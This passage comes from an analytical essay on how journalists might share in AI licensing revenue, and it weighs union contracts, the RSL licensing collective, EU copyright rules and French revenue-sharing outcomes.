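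Werdmuller first proposes stronger union contracts, citing the Writers Guilds' agreements with the Hollywood studios. Screenwriters are a good comparison for staff journalists because the studios usually own their scripts as works made for hire. Their contract still pays them residuals, which are fees for the reuse of their scripts. Writers can therefore earn money from later uses of work they do not own, if their union can negotiate it. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) puts three years of residuals for a one-hour programme on Netflix, Amazon or Disney+ at $89,370 under the new contract's first-year rates.

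The terms on AI are weaker. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says that under the 2023 contract, which followed a strike, studios promised to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer and not to force writers to use AI tools. The 2026 contract, which runs until 1 May 2030, also requires companies to notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

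Werdmuller overstates the protection this rule gives writers when he says they receive notice if studios intend to train models on their work. The notice goes to the union, and the Guild's summary mentions only licences for commercial systems, so a studio that trained a model for its own use might not have to tell anyone. The company must discuss payment if the Guild asks, but it does not have to pay.

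A newsroom union that copied these terms would be told about a licence but might get no share of the proceeds of a lawsuit. A better clause for The Seattle Times or Newsday would cover settlements and damages as well as licences, require the newspaper to disclose the amount, and give staff a fixed percentage. This would cost the newspapers nothing unless they received money from an AI company. The Seattle union would still have to weigh the clause against its demands for higher pay and protection from layoffs, and management could offer it as a cheap substitute for either.

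Freelancers would need a separate solution. A staff union's contract usually does not cover them, and American antitrust law makes it risky for independent contractors to negotiate prices together.

### Really Simple Licensing

Werdmuller's second proposal is a system that lets creators set and enforce terms for the use of their work online, such as Really Simple Licensing (RSL). RSL supplements robots.txt with machine-readable licence terms, so a publisher can allow ordinary search while refusing or charging for AI training and summaries, according to the RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)*. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit, also licenses its members' work collectively, the Reuters Institute reported. Ponsford's *Major publishers back universal AI licensing technology* reports that about 1,500 media organisations have endorsed RSL.

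Werdmuller wrote that "not a single major AI vendor" had agreed to comply. That appears to have been correct in September, and two months later the main AI developers still had no licence from the collective. On 12 November the collective, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, announced Yahoo as its first licensee (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo will use publishers' articles in Scout, its AI search engine. Yahoo is not a leading model developer and had already endorsed RSL, so its agreement is only weak evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft would sign.

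Yahoo pays one fee for access to everything in the collective. The fee is a percentage of Yahoo's revenue, and the percentage rises as that revenue grows, so a new company pays less at first. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to disclose the price. The collective divides the money according to how an AI product uses each publisher's work and whether it credits the publisher. Using an article to check a fact may earn its publisher less than other uses, according to the rules quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

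Mather Economics, which analyses publishers' businesses, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue, Guaglione reported. The estimate comes from an economic model, not from prices that AI companies have agreed to pay, and it can't be checked against Yahoo's fee, which is undisclosed.

RSL cannot make anyone buy a licence, and a crawler can ignore its terms as easily as it can ignore robots.txt. The terms would still help a publisher prove that it had refused permission. If Stein rules that training is fair use, AI companies will have little reason to buy licences for training, although they may still buy them to retrieve current articles.

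Even a successful collective might not pay the journalists. Werdmuller compares RSL to ASCAP, an American organisation that collects music royalties, but ASCAP pays songwriters their share directly rather than through their publishers. The Internet Licensing Collective pays publishers, and Guaglione describes no separate share for writers. Werdmuller points out that Reddit could earn money from RSL without paying the users who wrote the posts. A newspaper could do the same with its reporters. RSL is most promising for writers who publish on their own websites, because they are their own publishers.

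### The European Union's rules

Werdmuller wants the law to prevent publishers from keeping all the money from licensing creative work, and he recommends the EU's 2019 copyright directive as a model for reform. Article 15(5) of the directive gives writers an appropriate share, and Article 18 says that authors who license or transfer their exclusive rights should receive "appropriate and proportionate" remuneration.

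Article 15(5) matters more for staff journalists, who usually have no copyright to sell. Article 18 is more useful to freelancers because it covers agreements between authors and whoever acquires their rights. Article 18 sets no percentage, and a lump sum can sometimes satisfy it.

According to the European Federation of Journalists (2019), European federations of journalists raised concerns about the directive before it passed, and the European Commission replied that "every journalist" would have protection in contracts with publishers. Later that year, ILP Lab (2019) warned that countries could copy the wording of Article 15(5) into their own law without ensuring that freelancers received anything.

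The Commission's promise has not been kept everywhere. Romania denies the share to journalists who are employees or who have transferred their copyright, which excludes most of the people it might have helped, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The journalists' share*. Lithuania gives authors half of the revenue, Bulgaria at least 20 percent, and Greece 15 or 25 percent, depending on how many of a publisher's journalists are salaried. Most countries set no figure and provide no way to resolve disputes, so journalists have to negotiate for themselves.

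Article 15 would also be of limited use against the copying that The Seattle Times and Newsday allege. According to the text reproduced in *When harmonization leads to fragmentation*, the publisher's right expires two years after the end of the year of publication and does not cover anything first published before 6 June 2019. An equivalent American right would therefore not have covered the articles in WebText and WebText2, which were all published before that date. It would be much more useful for current articles that chatbots retrieve.

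### What European journalists have received

Kluwer Copyright Blog concluded in 2024 that journalists' right to a share of publishers' revenue from technology companies was not making a substantial difference to journalists' incomes. Publishers had earned less from these companies than they expected, and secrecy about their agreements made it hard to judge what share was appropriate.

France is the clearest example of the problem. If publishers and unions there cannot agree on a share, either side can take the dispute to a special commission. The results have varied widely.

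| French publisher | Journalists' share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agence France-Presse (AFP) | €275 a year for each full-time journalist | Agreed in 2022 for three years |
| Le Figaro | €220 a year | Offer rejected |
| 20 Minutes | 3% of the revenue | Offer rejected |
| EBRA (regional newspapers) | 18% | Set by the commission; a union appealed |
| Elo Presse | 50% | Requested by a union in January 2025 |

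The commission was still hearing the Elo Presse case in January 2026, a year after the union's request (Commission droits d'auteur droits voisins, 2026).

AFP's €275 is roughly a quarter of the annual value of the $48 raise that the Seattle union rejected. The payment did not arrive in February 2026, according to *Droits voisins* (2026), a leaflet from SNJ-CGT, one of the agency's unions. The union says that talks on a new agreement have stalled and that management wants to reduce the journalists' share. The union wants a percentage instead of a fixed sum, and access to AFP's contract with Google. It also says the two sides have not settled questions raised by AFP's recent agreement with the AI company Mistral.

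The amounts to share are also fairly small. An organisation that collects money from online platforms for 919 French publications received €21.4 million in 2025, according to *Rapport n° 720*, a report to the French Senate (Laugier, 2026). If journalists received a quarter of that, they would share about €5.4 million, an average of roughly €5,800 per publication to be split among all its journalists. The total excludes some of the largest agreements, including Le Monde's with OpenAI, so journalists at the biggest newspapers could receive much more.

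In March 2026 the French National Assembly considered a minimum share of 25 percent. Supporters argued that it would guarantee a fair division between publishers and journalists, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Laugier's summary of the bill that passed includes no minimum, but it does include a requirement that publishers tell journalists' organisations how much they have received. A Senate committee approved the bill in June.

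The disclosure duty may be the most useful part of the French system for American journalists, whose unions have struggled to learn how much AI companies pay for licences. A disclosure law would let them see the amounts without giving publishers new rights over AI companies, so critics of wider copyright should find it more acceptable. To help the staff of The Seattle Times and Newsday, the law would have to cover lawsuit settlements as well as licences, because AI companies often insist on keeping settlement terms confidential.
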